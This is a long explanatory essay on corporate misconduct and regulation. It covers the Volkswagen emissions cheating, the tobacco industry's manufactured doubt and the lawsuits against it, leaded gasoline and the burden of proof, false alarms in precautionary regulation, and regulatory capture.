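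More laboratory tests would not have exposed Volkswagen. Three inspections that each had an independent one-in-three chance of finding a fault would together find it about 70% of the time, but a Volkswagen would have passed all three laboratory tests. Measuring emissions in actual use exposed the company. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found in 2014 that the cars emitted too much on the road. The EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted to the devices in September 2015.

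By then the practice had gone on for most of a decade. The American notice of violation covered cars from model years 2009 to 2015, and German prosecutors say the conduct began in November 2006. Fortune (2016) reported that more than 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

High emissions on the road do not alone prove a breach. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026) explains that when the High Court in London ruled on claims against other carmakers in July 2026, it required claimants to prove that a device was meant to make the car run differently during the test. The court found such devices in various Mercedes and Peugeot/Citroën cars but in none of the sampled Fords, Renaults or Nissans. Appeals are likely. The same measurements could have yielded more violations under a broader legal definition, so the amount of recorded misconduct depends on that definition as well as on the instruments.

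### What followed for Volkswagen

Volkswagen paid more than $20 billion in penalties and compensation in the United States, and it puts the total cost of the scandal so far at about €33 billion. Penalties for individuals have come much more slowly. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Trend's *Manažéri Volkswagenu sú vinní, súd v kauze Dieselgate rozhodol* reports that a senior manager in diesel development received four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive technology two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. The verdicts are not final because the defendants have appealed.

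The conviction of Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, became final in December 2025. He received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, denies any criminal responsibility, and the court has provisionally halted his case because of his health. The last of five large trials in Braunschweig has opened with six defendants, more than eleven years after the diesel scandal broke. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*.

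Volkswagen also settled its own claims against its former executives in 2021. Stadler was to contribute €4.1 million, although lawyers for a group of investors put the damage attributed to him at around €300 million. In 2026 an appeals court in Celle invalidated the shareholders' approval of his settlement because the company had not told them enough about what he could afford. That ruling, which dpa-AFX describes in *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*, is not final either.

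## Manufactured doubt and delay in the tobacco case

Volkswagen's cheating went undetected because nobody measured the exhaust on the road. By contrast, independent scientists published strong evidence from 1950 onwards that cigarettes were harmful, but for decades the cigarette companies persuaded enough people that this evidence was weak.

### Telling manufactured doubt from honest disagreement

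Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, define manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts and evidence to promote an agenda, often for financial gain. They compared the tobacco industry with the coal industry, the sugar industry, a pesticide maker and a group of scientists who disputed climate research, and listed 28 tactics. All five groups attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated language and tried to influence government.

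Using these five tactics doesn't by itself show that someone is manufacturing doubt, because honest people use some of them too. Good scientists, for example, criticize weak study designs. Goldberg and Vandenberg chose groups already known for deception and did not compare them with honest critics, so their list can't show which tactics honest critics avoid.

A better test is whether a company publicly disputes what its own experts privately accept. In 1981 an independent study linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade group, claimed in advertisements that the study contained a statistical error. A federal judge later found that, according to the industry's own consultants, the institute knew the study was correct and contained no such error. The appeals court repeated this finding in a 2009 opinion excerpted in Tobacco Control Laws' *United States,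 et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*.

Manufacturing doubt also differs from concealment. DuPont kept its findings about PFOA in its own files, which worked because hardly anyone else was studying the chemical. A company manufactures doubt when outsiders have already found the harm, so it can only influence how people interpret the findings.

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal documents, but they can see what standard of proof it demands. According to *The Science for Profit Model*, the tobacco industry called for rejecting any study that did not show at least a doubling of risk. Secondhand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20% and of heart disease by about 30%, so this rule would have excluded the evidence for both, however good the studies were. Epidemiologists have legitimate reasons to be wary of small increases, since a hidden difference between two groups can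 easily produce one. But if a disease kills 1,000 in every 100,000 people, a 30% increase means 300 more deaths that a fixed cut-off would leave out.

### The evidence and the industry's response

Researchers studied smoking and lung cancer in two main ways. In case-control studies, they asked lung cancer patients and similar people without the disease how much they had smoked. In cohort studies, they followed smokers and nonsmokers for years and counted the deaths. *Maintaining momentum*, a history of lung cancer in the United States, describes a case-control study that Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published in 1950, which found a strong association between smoking and the disease.

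The companies responded jointly in 1954, when their chief executives and John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how Hill persuaded the executives to fund science rather than shun it, and to use it to amplify the sceptics. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the campaign depended on giving academics a financial tie to the industry. A university scientist who doubted the link between smoking and cancer was far more useful to the companies than an employee who did.

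The evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was extensive by 1964, when the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, published his report on smoking. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the odds of being a smoker were about 5.4 times as high among lung cancer patients as among people without the disease across 25 case-control studies, and smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of nonsmokers in seven cohort studies.

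Two studies by the American Tobacco Company found no extra deaths among tobacco workers, many of whom smoked, compared with the general public. The Surgeon General's committee dismissed both studies. People well enough to hold a job tend to be healthier than average, which can hide the effect of smoking, and the company had not recorded which workers smoked.

Experts disagree about when honest doubt ended. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* gives 1954 as the date when scientists considered the link proven. Judge Gladys Kessler, who tried the federal government's case against the industry, placed the consensus in 1964. But she also found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964 while denying it in public (Kessler, 2006, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*). On her account, an independent scientist could reasonably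 have remained unconvinced in 1958, but the companies' denials were already dishonest.

The campaign continued after 1964. In a 1972 memo to the Tobacco Institute's president, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the institute, wrote that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The wiki SourceWatch reproduces the memo from Kessler's findings.

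Doubt could keep people smoking without convincing them that cigarettes were safe, because it gave them a reason to put off quitting. Low-tar cigarettes gave them another reason, though the companies knew from their own research that smokers of these brands unconsciously take more or deeper puffs to get their usual dose of nicotine. Low-tar brands grew from 2% of cigarette sales in 1967 to 81.9% in 1998, according to the Department of Justice's 2010 petition to the Supreme Court, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*.

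The companies could also delay regulators directly. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy held up the EPA's assessment of secondhand smoke for two and a half years, until December 1992.

### Why smokers lost in court

Before the 1990s, American tobacco regulation amounted to little more than modest limits on advertising, and Congress exempted tobacco from several health statutes, which left liability suits as the remaining legal check. The first smoker sued in 1954. *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* (Levin, 1987) reported that by 1987 the companies could boast that they had never lost a verdict or paid to settle any of nearly 300 suits. Over the same years, asbestos makers faced such heavy losses that the largest went bankrupt.

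To win a suit against a tobacco company, a smoker first had to prove that cigarettes had caused his own illness. Even if he could show that cigarettes cause cancer in general, he had to rule out other causes of his own cancer. In the 125 suits filed between 1954 and 1978, the companies argued that nobody had proved a connection between smoking and disease, according to *Settlement, Tobacco*. Few of these suits reached trial.

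The companies also argued that smokers had assumed the risk. Under this traditional defence, a person who knowingly and voluntarily accepts a danger can't recover anything for the injury. The defence is difficult to reconcile with the first argument, because a smoker can hardly have accepted a risk that the manufacturer says is unproven. But a defendant may plead both and needs only one to succeed. The publicity around the 1964 report therefore helped smokers prove causation but made it harder for them to claim they hadn't known the danger.

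In the 1980s smokers who sued relied more on the companies' failure to warn them and on addiction, which undermines the idea that smoking is a free choice. The companies replied that federal law on cigarette advertising overrode state law on warnings. Justia's *Tobacco Lawsuits Alleging Product Defects* explains that smokers won some jury verdicts in this period but generally lost them on appeal. The best-known plaintiff was Rose Cipollone, who died in 1984. A jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

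Finally, the companies deliberately created great and unnecessary expense for anyone who challenged them, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to the Surgeon General's 2014 report. As a result, only a tiny share of injured smokers sued. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* recounts that a Los Angeles jury estimated that share at one in 28,000 for California. If that is right and every claimant won $1 million, the expected penalty would be about $36 for each person harmed. The jury multiplied $1 million by 28,000 and awarded $28 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $28 million.

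A later Florida case suggests how much the burden of proof had protected the companies. In 1999 the jury in *Engle*, a class action, found that cigarettes were addictive and caused 20 diseases, and that the companies had conspired to hide the danger. It later awarded $145 billion in punitive damages. In 2006 Florida's supreme court reversed the award and broke up the class, but it let former members sue separately and rely on the jury's findings about the companies' conduct. They filed around 8,000 cases. By the end of 2013 smokers or their families had won 71 of 105 verdicts. Juries by then had also seen the companies' internal documents, so the lighter burden of proof may not explain all of the change.

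### The states and the 1998 settlement

From 1994, state governments sued tobacco companies to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. The companies' best defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was weaker against the states, which had made no such choice. The states could also afford a long case. In Minnesota's suit, the court ordered the release of millions of pages of internal documents, which showed that the industry had concealed what it knew about smoking.

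In June 1997 the state attorneys general and the companies agreed on a national settlement that needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain introduced the resulting bill, which would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over cigarettes and set aside $2.5 billion a year for tobacco control. It would also have fined the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30% within five years and 60% within ten. The fine would not have required proof of new misconduct, and it would have given the companies a reason to use their marketing knowledge to reduce youth smoking.

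The bill failed in 1998. Later that year the companies and 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which contained none of these provisions. The companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years, accepted limits on marketing, and dissolved three industry bodies, including the Tobacco Institute and the research council that had grown out of Hill's committee. The states could spend the money as they liked. HHS cites observers who were most disappointed that the states did not keep using it to fund comprehensive tobacco control.

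### The racketeering case

In September 1999 the federal government sued nine manufacturers and two trade organisations under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress had written mainly to fight organised crime. RICO applies when a group carries out a pattern of crimes, which can include fraud by mail or wire. The government had to prove that the companies had knowingly deceived the public, not just that cigarettes are dangerous.

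After a nine-month trial, Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the defendants had done so for about fifty years. The direct evidence she cited included a 1971 television interview in which the president of Philip Morris denied that smoking endangered pregnant women or their infants, contradicting what his head of research had told him two years earlier. She expected further violations from every manufacturer except Liggett, the smallest. She also held that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market.

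By then the companies had already defeated the government's demand for $280 billion, which it traced to sales between 1971 and 2001 to people who became addicted before age 21. In February 2005, during the trial, an appeals court ruled two to one that RICO did not allow disgorgement, the surrender of illegal profits, in this suit.

The dispute was over the statute's wording, which lets judges issue orders to "prevent and restrain" violations. Judge Sentelle (2005), in *United States of America, Appellee v. Philip Morris Usa Inc., et al*, held that this covers only forward-looking remedies, and that disgorgement addresses the past. He noted that Congress had provided other penalties for past conduct, including forfeiture in criminal cases. Judge Tatel dissented, arguing that courts should be free to decide which remedies would prevent new violations. The economics of deterrence favour Tatel,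 since a company that expects to keep its gains has more reason to offend again. But Sentelle's argument was about what Congress had authorised, which economics could not settle.

The ruling also blocked remedies for addicted smokers. A government expert witness had recommended a programme to help people quit, at a cost of $130 billion over 25 years. At the end of the trial the government cut its request to $10 billion over five years, on the orders of political appointees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Kessler thought such a programme would unquestionably serve the public, but concluded she could not order it. On appeal, the government argued that the companies would continue the harm with each future sale to a smoker they had addicted by fraud. The appeals court rejected this argument in 2009 because RICO allowed courts only to prevent future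 violations, not the future effects of past ones.

Kessler could still ban the terms "light" and "low tar", keep the companies' documents public, and make the companies pay the government's legal costs. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* put those costs at more than $140 million, about one two-thousandth of the $280 billion. She also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about the dangers of smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Timeline* records how long they took to do so.

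| Date | Event | Years since the order |
|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | Kessler orders the corrective statements | 0 |
| May 2009 | The appeals court upholds her finding of liability and most remedies | 2.8 |
| June 2010 | The Supreme Court declines to hear the case | 3.9 |
| November 2012 | Kessler issues the exact wording | 6.3 |
| May 2015 | The appeals court removes a sentence saying that the companies "deliberately deceived the American public" | 8.8 |
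| April 2017 | The appeals court removes the phrase "Here is the truth" | 10.7 |
| November 2017 | The statements first appear in newspapers and on television | 11.3 |
| July 2023 | Shops that sell cigarettes begin to display them | 16.9 |

The companies lost most of these appeals but still benefited, because they did not have to publish the statements while the wording was in dispute. Some of their objections had legal merit. The 2005 ruling on money also gave them grounds to contest the statements, because a sentence about past deception is hard to justify if RICO allows only forward-looking remedies. Delay is especially valuable against an order of this kind because a late warning can't be made up to someone who took up smoking in 2008 and was addicted by 2017, the way a late payment can be made up with interest.

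### How much litigation reduced smoking

The National Health Interview Survey, a large government survey, found that 42.4% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24.7% in 1997 and 11.6% in 2022. More than half of the decline in percentage points came before the Master Settlement and before any smoker had collected on a verdict. According to HHS, the first to collect was Grady Carter, who sued in 1991 and was paid in 2001. Litigation therefore can't explain much of the early decline. Health information, taxes and restrictions on smoking in public are more likely causes, though the survey can't separate their effects.

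Smoking then fell faster, by about 3% of its level each year after 1997 compared with 1.7% before. The settlement probably contributed by raising prices. Payments of $200 billion over 25 years come to $8 billion a year. Americans bought 343 billion cigarettes in 2006, or about 17 billion packs, so passing on the whole cost would have added about 47 cents a pack. If a pack would otherwise have cost $3.50, that is an increase of 13%. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%, so this increase would have reduced it by about 5%.

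That is a worthwhile effect, but smoking fell by more than half after 1997. A 2009 increase in the federal cigarette tax added 62 cents a pack, and many states raised their own taxes. Smoke-free laws spread over the same period, and some smokers later switched to electronic cigarettes. Litigation contributed to some of these measures. In 1997, for example, the companies settled a suit by flight attendants and agreed to support a ban on smoking on flights to and from the United States.

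The best argument for litigation is that it produced the industry's internal documents, which no regulator had obtained. Lawyers used them in later suits, and researchers used them to show how the industry worked. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* credits the first research on such documents, in 1995, with changing how health officials dealt with the industry. Many officials had treated the companies as partners and accepted voluntary marketing codes. A 1989 planning document for a major British-based company showed that the industry knew such codes were ineffective and promoted them to head off binding rules.

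But the Master Settlement came 45 years after the companies began their joint campaign. Kessler put deaths from smoking at more than 400,000 a year, so earlier action that prevented only 5% of them would have saved 20,000 lives a year. The companies also remained profitable. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, earned more than $10 billion in operating income from cigarettes and cigars in 2024. The companies could raise prices for customers who found it hard to quit, so smokers bore much of the cost of the settlement.

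Kessler also found that the companies' position had remained virtually unchanged since the 1950s and that they were reasonably likely to commit new violations. The companies told the appeals court that they had admitted for years that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, but the court upheld her finding. Litigation exposed the fraud and probably sped up the decline in smoking, but other measures account for most of it.

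### Later regulation and the Canadian settlement

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over the manufacture, distribution and marketing of tobacco, using language from the bill that had failed in 1998. The agency can limit nicotine but cannot reduce it to zero or ban cigarettes outright. In January 2025 it proposed a limit low enough to make cigarettes minimally addictive or nonaddictive. Later that month the incoming Trump administration withdrew a separate plan to ban menthol cigarettes.

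Canadian smokers waited even longer for compensation. Two groups in Quebec sued in 1998, and in March 2019 an appeals court upheld damages of C$13.5 billion. The companies then obtained creditor protection, which suspended the award and claims by all ten provinces for more than C$500 billion, according to *Perspective on Cancer Control*. In March 2025 an Ontario court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion, including about C$4 billion for the Quebec smokers. The whole settlement is less than 7% of what the provinces alone had claimed. The companies are to pay much of it out of future earnings, so the provinces will receive their full share only if Canadians keep buying cigarettes.

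## The burden of proof in the leaded gasoline case

Manufactured doubt helped the cigarette companies because they could keep selling until somebody proved harm. If they had needed to prove first that cigarettes were safe, the same doubt would have kept cigarettes off the market. The burden of proof falls on whichever side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. A legal system can let a company sell a new product until someone shows that it is dangerous, or keep the product off the market until someone shows that it is safe.

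Both rules lead to mistakes. A regulator who allows a harmful product makes a false negative, and one who restricts a harmless product makes a false positive. According to the National Academies, the economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that the standard of proof should depend on the cost and probability of each mistake. Let p be the chance that a product is harmful, H the loss from allowing it if it is, and B the benefit given up by banning it if it isn't. A ban costs less on average when

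p × H > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B / (B + H)

If H and B are equal, the regulator should ban the product once harm is more likely than not. If H is 19 times B, a 5% chance of harm is enough. Page concluded that a reasonable doubt may justify action when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit. But someone has to estimate H, B and the chance of harm, and the seller has a reason to exaggerate B.

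### How leaded gasoline reached the market

Engines knock when fuel ignites too early, which limits their power. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of gasoline prevented knocking, at a cost of about a penny (Kovarik, *Ethyl*, 2005). When the US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might endanger the public, Thomas Midgley, who managed the laboratory, replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began in February 1923. In 1924, GM, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to market the additive.

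Making tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded gasoline, was dangerous. Seven workers died at the GM and DuPont plants between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, but outsiders did not connect the deaths. Then five men at a Standard Oil refinery died within a week in October 1924, some after hallucinations and violent delirium. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. Historians' totals for deaths at all the plants range from about a dozen to 19.

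The companies said that the diluted additive was safe for motorists. Their main evidence was animal experiments by the federal Bureau of Mines. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that GM paid for the experiments and that Ethyl had the right to approve drafts before publication. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead, and other scientists objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated, so lead dust could not build up as it would in a street.

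In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington, where the two sides argued over the burden of proof. A doctor who had treated the refinery workers wanted leaded gasoline withheld until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed.

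The companies also claimed that nothing else would prevent knocking, which made the benefit of lead look larger than it was. In October 1921 Midgley had driven a car to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30% alcohol, and had praised alcohol's resistance to knocking. He estimated that making alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, which was a real drawback. But a Department of Commerce report, unreleased at the time of the conference, showed that two dozen other countries routinely used antiknock additives other than lead, mostly alcohol. If lead had been kept off the market, motorists would have lost only its advantage over the next best additive.

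The conference lasted less than seven hours. Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers over seven months. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the product's distribution and use. It also warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research, but the Public Health Service never did. The Service recommended a maximum concentration, which Ethyl readily accepted, and sales resumed. The committee's finding was defensible as a provisional answer, but a seven-month study could hardly detect a disease that takes years to develop, and nobody had a duty to investigate further.

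### Kehoe and Patterson

For the next 40 years, Ethyl and GM paid for all research on the additive. The tobacco industry's research had to compete with strong independent evidence, but the lead companies' scientists produced almost all the evidence on leaded gasoline. The most influential of them was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who ran a Cincinnati laboratory founded with $130,000 from Ethyl, DuPont and GM. He held that there was no case against leaded gasoline without evidence that it had harmed the public.

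Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and not very harmful. Critics pointed out that the second group breathed the same factory air. He then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead there too, and drew the same conclusion. But lead from human activity had also reached the village. A study in which everyone carries extra lead cannot show what people would be like without it.

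Clair Patterson, a geochemist known for dating the Earth, exposed this mistake in 1965. His measurements required samples free of stray lead, which he found almost everywhere. Using Greenland ice, ancient mummies and fish from the deep Pacific, Patterson and his colleagues estimated that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. The level Kehoe called "normal" was typical of modern people but far above the natural level. This refuted the argument that human bodies had always coped with that much lead, though it did not prove that leaded gasoline had made anyone ill.

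Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, and later lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe testified that there was still no evidence of a danger to public health. Patterson replied that harm increases continuously with exposure, so counting only people who were obviously poisoned would miss most of it.

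The burden of proof was especially heavy because few scientists had instruments that could detect traces of lead. Such instruments became common only in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Getting the Lead Out* (Mielke and Egendorf, 2023). For about four decades, then, the rule that leaded gasoline could stay on sale until someone proved harm was in practice permission to sell it.

### Ethyl Corporation v. EPA

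The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973, after a court had given it 30 days to decide, the agency required refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The EPA estimated that the change would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. An industry advertisement put the waste at a million barrels a day.

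Ethyl, DuPont and others sued, and in December 1974 a three-judge panel set the rule aside by two votes to one. The full D.C. Circuit reinstated it by five to four in 1976, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The companies had argued that the EPA must prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. Judge Skelly Wright answered that a hurricane can endanger a town it ends up missing. He also held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can justify a rule, as it can under Page's threshold.

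The companies also wanted the EPA to show that lead from gasoline was dangerous by itself. Wright used an example to explain why this would not work. Suppose gasoline adds 30 micrograms of lead to each 100 grams of a person's blood, and food adds another 30. Neither amount would be a threat alone, but a total of 60 clearly would. A regulator who had to judge each source separately could never act on any of them, except perhaps lead paint.

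Wright gave four reasons why waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of the law. Harm from low exposure might appear only after a lifetime, and Americans had lived with the then-current level of emissions for at most 20 years. Everyone breathed lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. Lead also came from several sources, and researchers could not decently give people high doses as an experiment. The court therefore did not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but the agency could not act on hunches and had to justify its conclusions rationally.

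The ruling lowered the standard of proof but left the burden with the EPA rather than requiring Ethyl to show that lead was safe. The decision also depended on the wording of one provision. Congress had dropped a House version of it that required specific findings, and Wright read another section of the same Act as demanding proof of actual harm. The lower standard mattered because, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduced children's IQ did not appear until 1979, six years after the EPA issued its rule.

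### The part played by catalytic converters

Health regulation was one reason lead disappeared from gasoline. Another was that lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting to clean exhaust gases and meet the Clean Air Act's limits on other pollutants. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would install converters and that lead would have to go. In January 1973 the EPA issued a separate rule requiring the sale of some unleaded gasoline, which the courts upheld in 1974. That rule was much easier to justify than the health regulation. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011) contrasts the undisputed damage to converters with the lack of agreement about the danger to people.

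The two rules overlapped so much that their effects are hard to separate. The health rule limited the average lead content of all gasoline, including unleaded. A refiner whose sales were 60% unleaded could put 1.25 grams of lead in each leaded gallon and still average 0.5. Much of the required reduction would therefore happen anyway as drivers replaced old cars with new ones that had converters. But only the health rule limited lead in fuel for older cars and gave the EPA a reason to keep lead out even if someone invented a converter that could tolerate it.

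Most leaded gasoline had left the American market by the end of 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Other countries took longer, and sales for road use ended worldwide in August 2021. Mielke and Egendorf noted in 2023 that piston-engine aircraft still used leaded fuel.

### The damage and the recovery

In 1979 Herbert Needleman, who later wrote the history of leaded gasoline with Gee, published a study of lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. Children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs, by about five points on average. The industry called this difference small, but it has a large effect at the extremes. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the average falls to 95, the share of children below 70 rises from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1%.

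In 2022, McFarland and colleagues estimated the national damage. As Mielke and Egendorf describe the study, the team calculated the blood lead levels that Americans alive in 2015 had as young children, then used existing research on lead's effect on the brain to convert those levels into lost IQ points. More than 170 million people, over half the population, had reached at least 5 micrograms per decilitre. The total loss was about 824 million points, or roughly 2.6 per person.

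*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* attributes all of this loss to leaded gasoline. That overstates gasoline's share, because lead in blood also comes from paint and food. The conversion into IQ points is also uncertain. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, criticised an analysis that pooled seven long-term studies, one of the main attempts to measure the relationship. She suspected that differences between families explained part of the link. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had chosen their measure of exposure in advance, with her agreement. That answers the charge that they picked the most striking result, but not her concern about family differences. I would treat 824 million as a rough estimate of the harm from all childhood lead, with gasoline a major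 contributor.

The evidence of recovery is stronger. Between 1976 and 1980, refiners halved their use of lead, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. By 1999–2002, the share of American children aged one to five with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre had fallen by 98%, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, an account by two people who worked on the rule. Limits on lead in paint and food cans also contributed. But *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, compared repeated blood surveys with the lead content of local gasoline and found that blood lead declined in every country it examined. Countries removed lead from gasoline at different times, so other measures that happened to coincide are unlikely to explain all the declines.

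### How often precaution is mistaken

Leaded gasoline is a false negative, and a history made up of such cases would make every ban look wise. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for the opposite mistake. They checked 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation against scientific reviews. A case counted as a false positive only if regulation had actually occurred and the evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

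Only four cases qualified: warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, extra maize planting against a crop disease that did not return, and the 1976 swine flu vaccinations. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to involve real risks, and the evidence on another third was unsettled. In most of the others, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only part of the risk, or removing one danger would have created another.

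Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of this count labelled many uncertain risks as real. He said, for example, that the count treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of causation. His objection could change the result a great deal. If 29 of the settled cases were real risks and four were false alarms, the false alarms made up four in 33, or about one in eight. Reclassifying ten of the real risks as false alarms would raise that to 14 in 33.

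The count also depends on a burden of proof, since a ban is classed as a false alarm only if someone shows that the product was safe, which is hard to do once nobody is using it. The count also leaves out rules that respond too strongly to a real danger. Viscusi (2024) argues that American regulations often cost an inordinate amount for each life they save. The four cases therefore show that clear false alarms are hard to find, which is a weaker claim than Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of them is misplaced.

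It can also be reasonable to act on a warning that turns out to be false. In 1976 a new flu strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic killed an American soldier, and the government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. The pandemic never came, and the vaccinations led to some deaths. But the milder of the two previous pandemics had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, the money was worth spending as long as the probability of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. The deaths raise that threshold and strengthen the case for one adviser's proposal to make the vaccine and store it until the danger became clearer.

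Even a justified restriction can do damage if the replacement is harmful. Oil companies replaced lead largely with the chemical MTBE, which reduced smog. By the end of the 1990s, MTBE had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country (McGarity 2019, *MTBE*). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to assess likely substitutes, but only before it prohibited an additive. Wright observed that this requirement did not, on its face, apply to the 1973 rule, because that rule only reduced lead.

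## Regulatory capture and lobbying

The *Ethyl* decision let the EPA act on incomplete evidence, but a lower standard of proof helps only if the officials who apply it are trying to protect the public. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator towards the industry's interest and away from the public's. People often allege capture after a disaster, but proving it is much harder.

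### From Stigler to a stricter test

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This challenged the view that governments regulate mainly to correct market failures. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which may protect customers from incompetent practitioners but also keeps out competitors and lets existing practitioners charge more. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that people now identify his article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although it never used the phrase.

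Stigler proposed inferring a law's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method will almost always find capture, because almost every rule makes somebody richer. For example, Viscusi noticed that large companies stopped asking for changes to a federal limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the limit because it raised costs for newcomers. But a rule can also survive because laws are hard to change or because the public supports it.

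Carpenter and Moss therefore require three things of anyone who alleges capture. They must say what the public interest was, specifically enough that others could show the account to be wrong. They must show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. And they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. The definition also covers only regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly" misdirected, so one bad decision doesn't qualify.

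The first requirement is the most contentious, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, a publication on economics and politics, that it could be defined by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. An agency is then captured if the industry has diverted it from the statute's purpose. This test works well for agencies but badly when the industry has succeeded by getting a new statute passed.

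Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public $100 million a year in net benefits, and lobbying reduces this to $60 million. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule. If lobbying instead made the rule cost the public a net $10 million a year, capture would be strong, and abolishing or completely replacing the rule would be better than keeping it. They suspect that strong capture is far less common.

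Stigler worried about industries that obtain rules to keep out competitors. Recent complaints are mostly about industries that get rules weakened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Deregulation is a poor remedy for corrosive capture, since it may be what the industry wanted.

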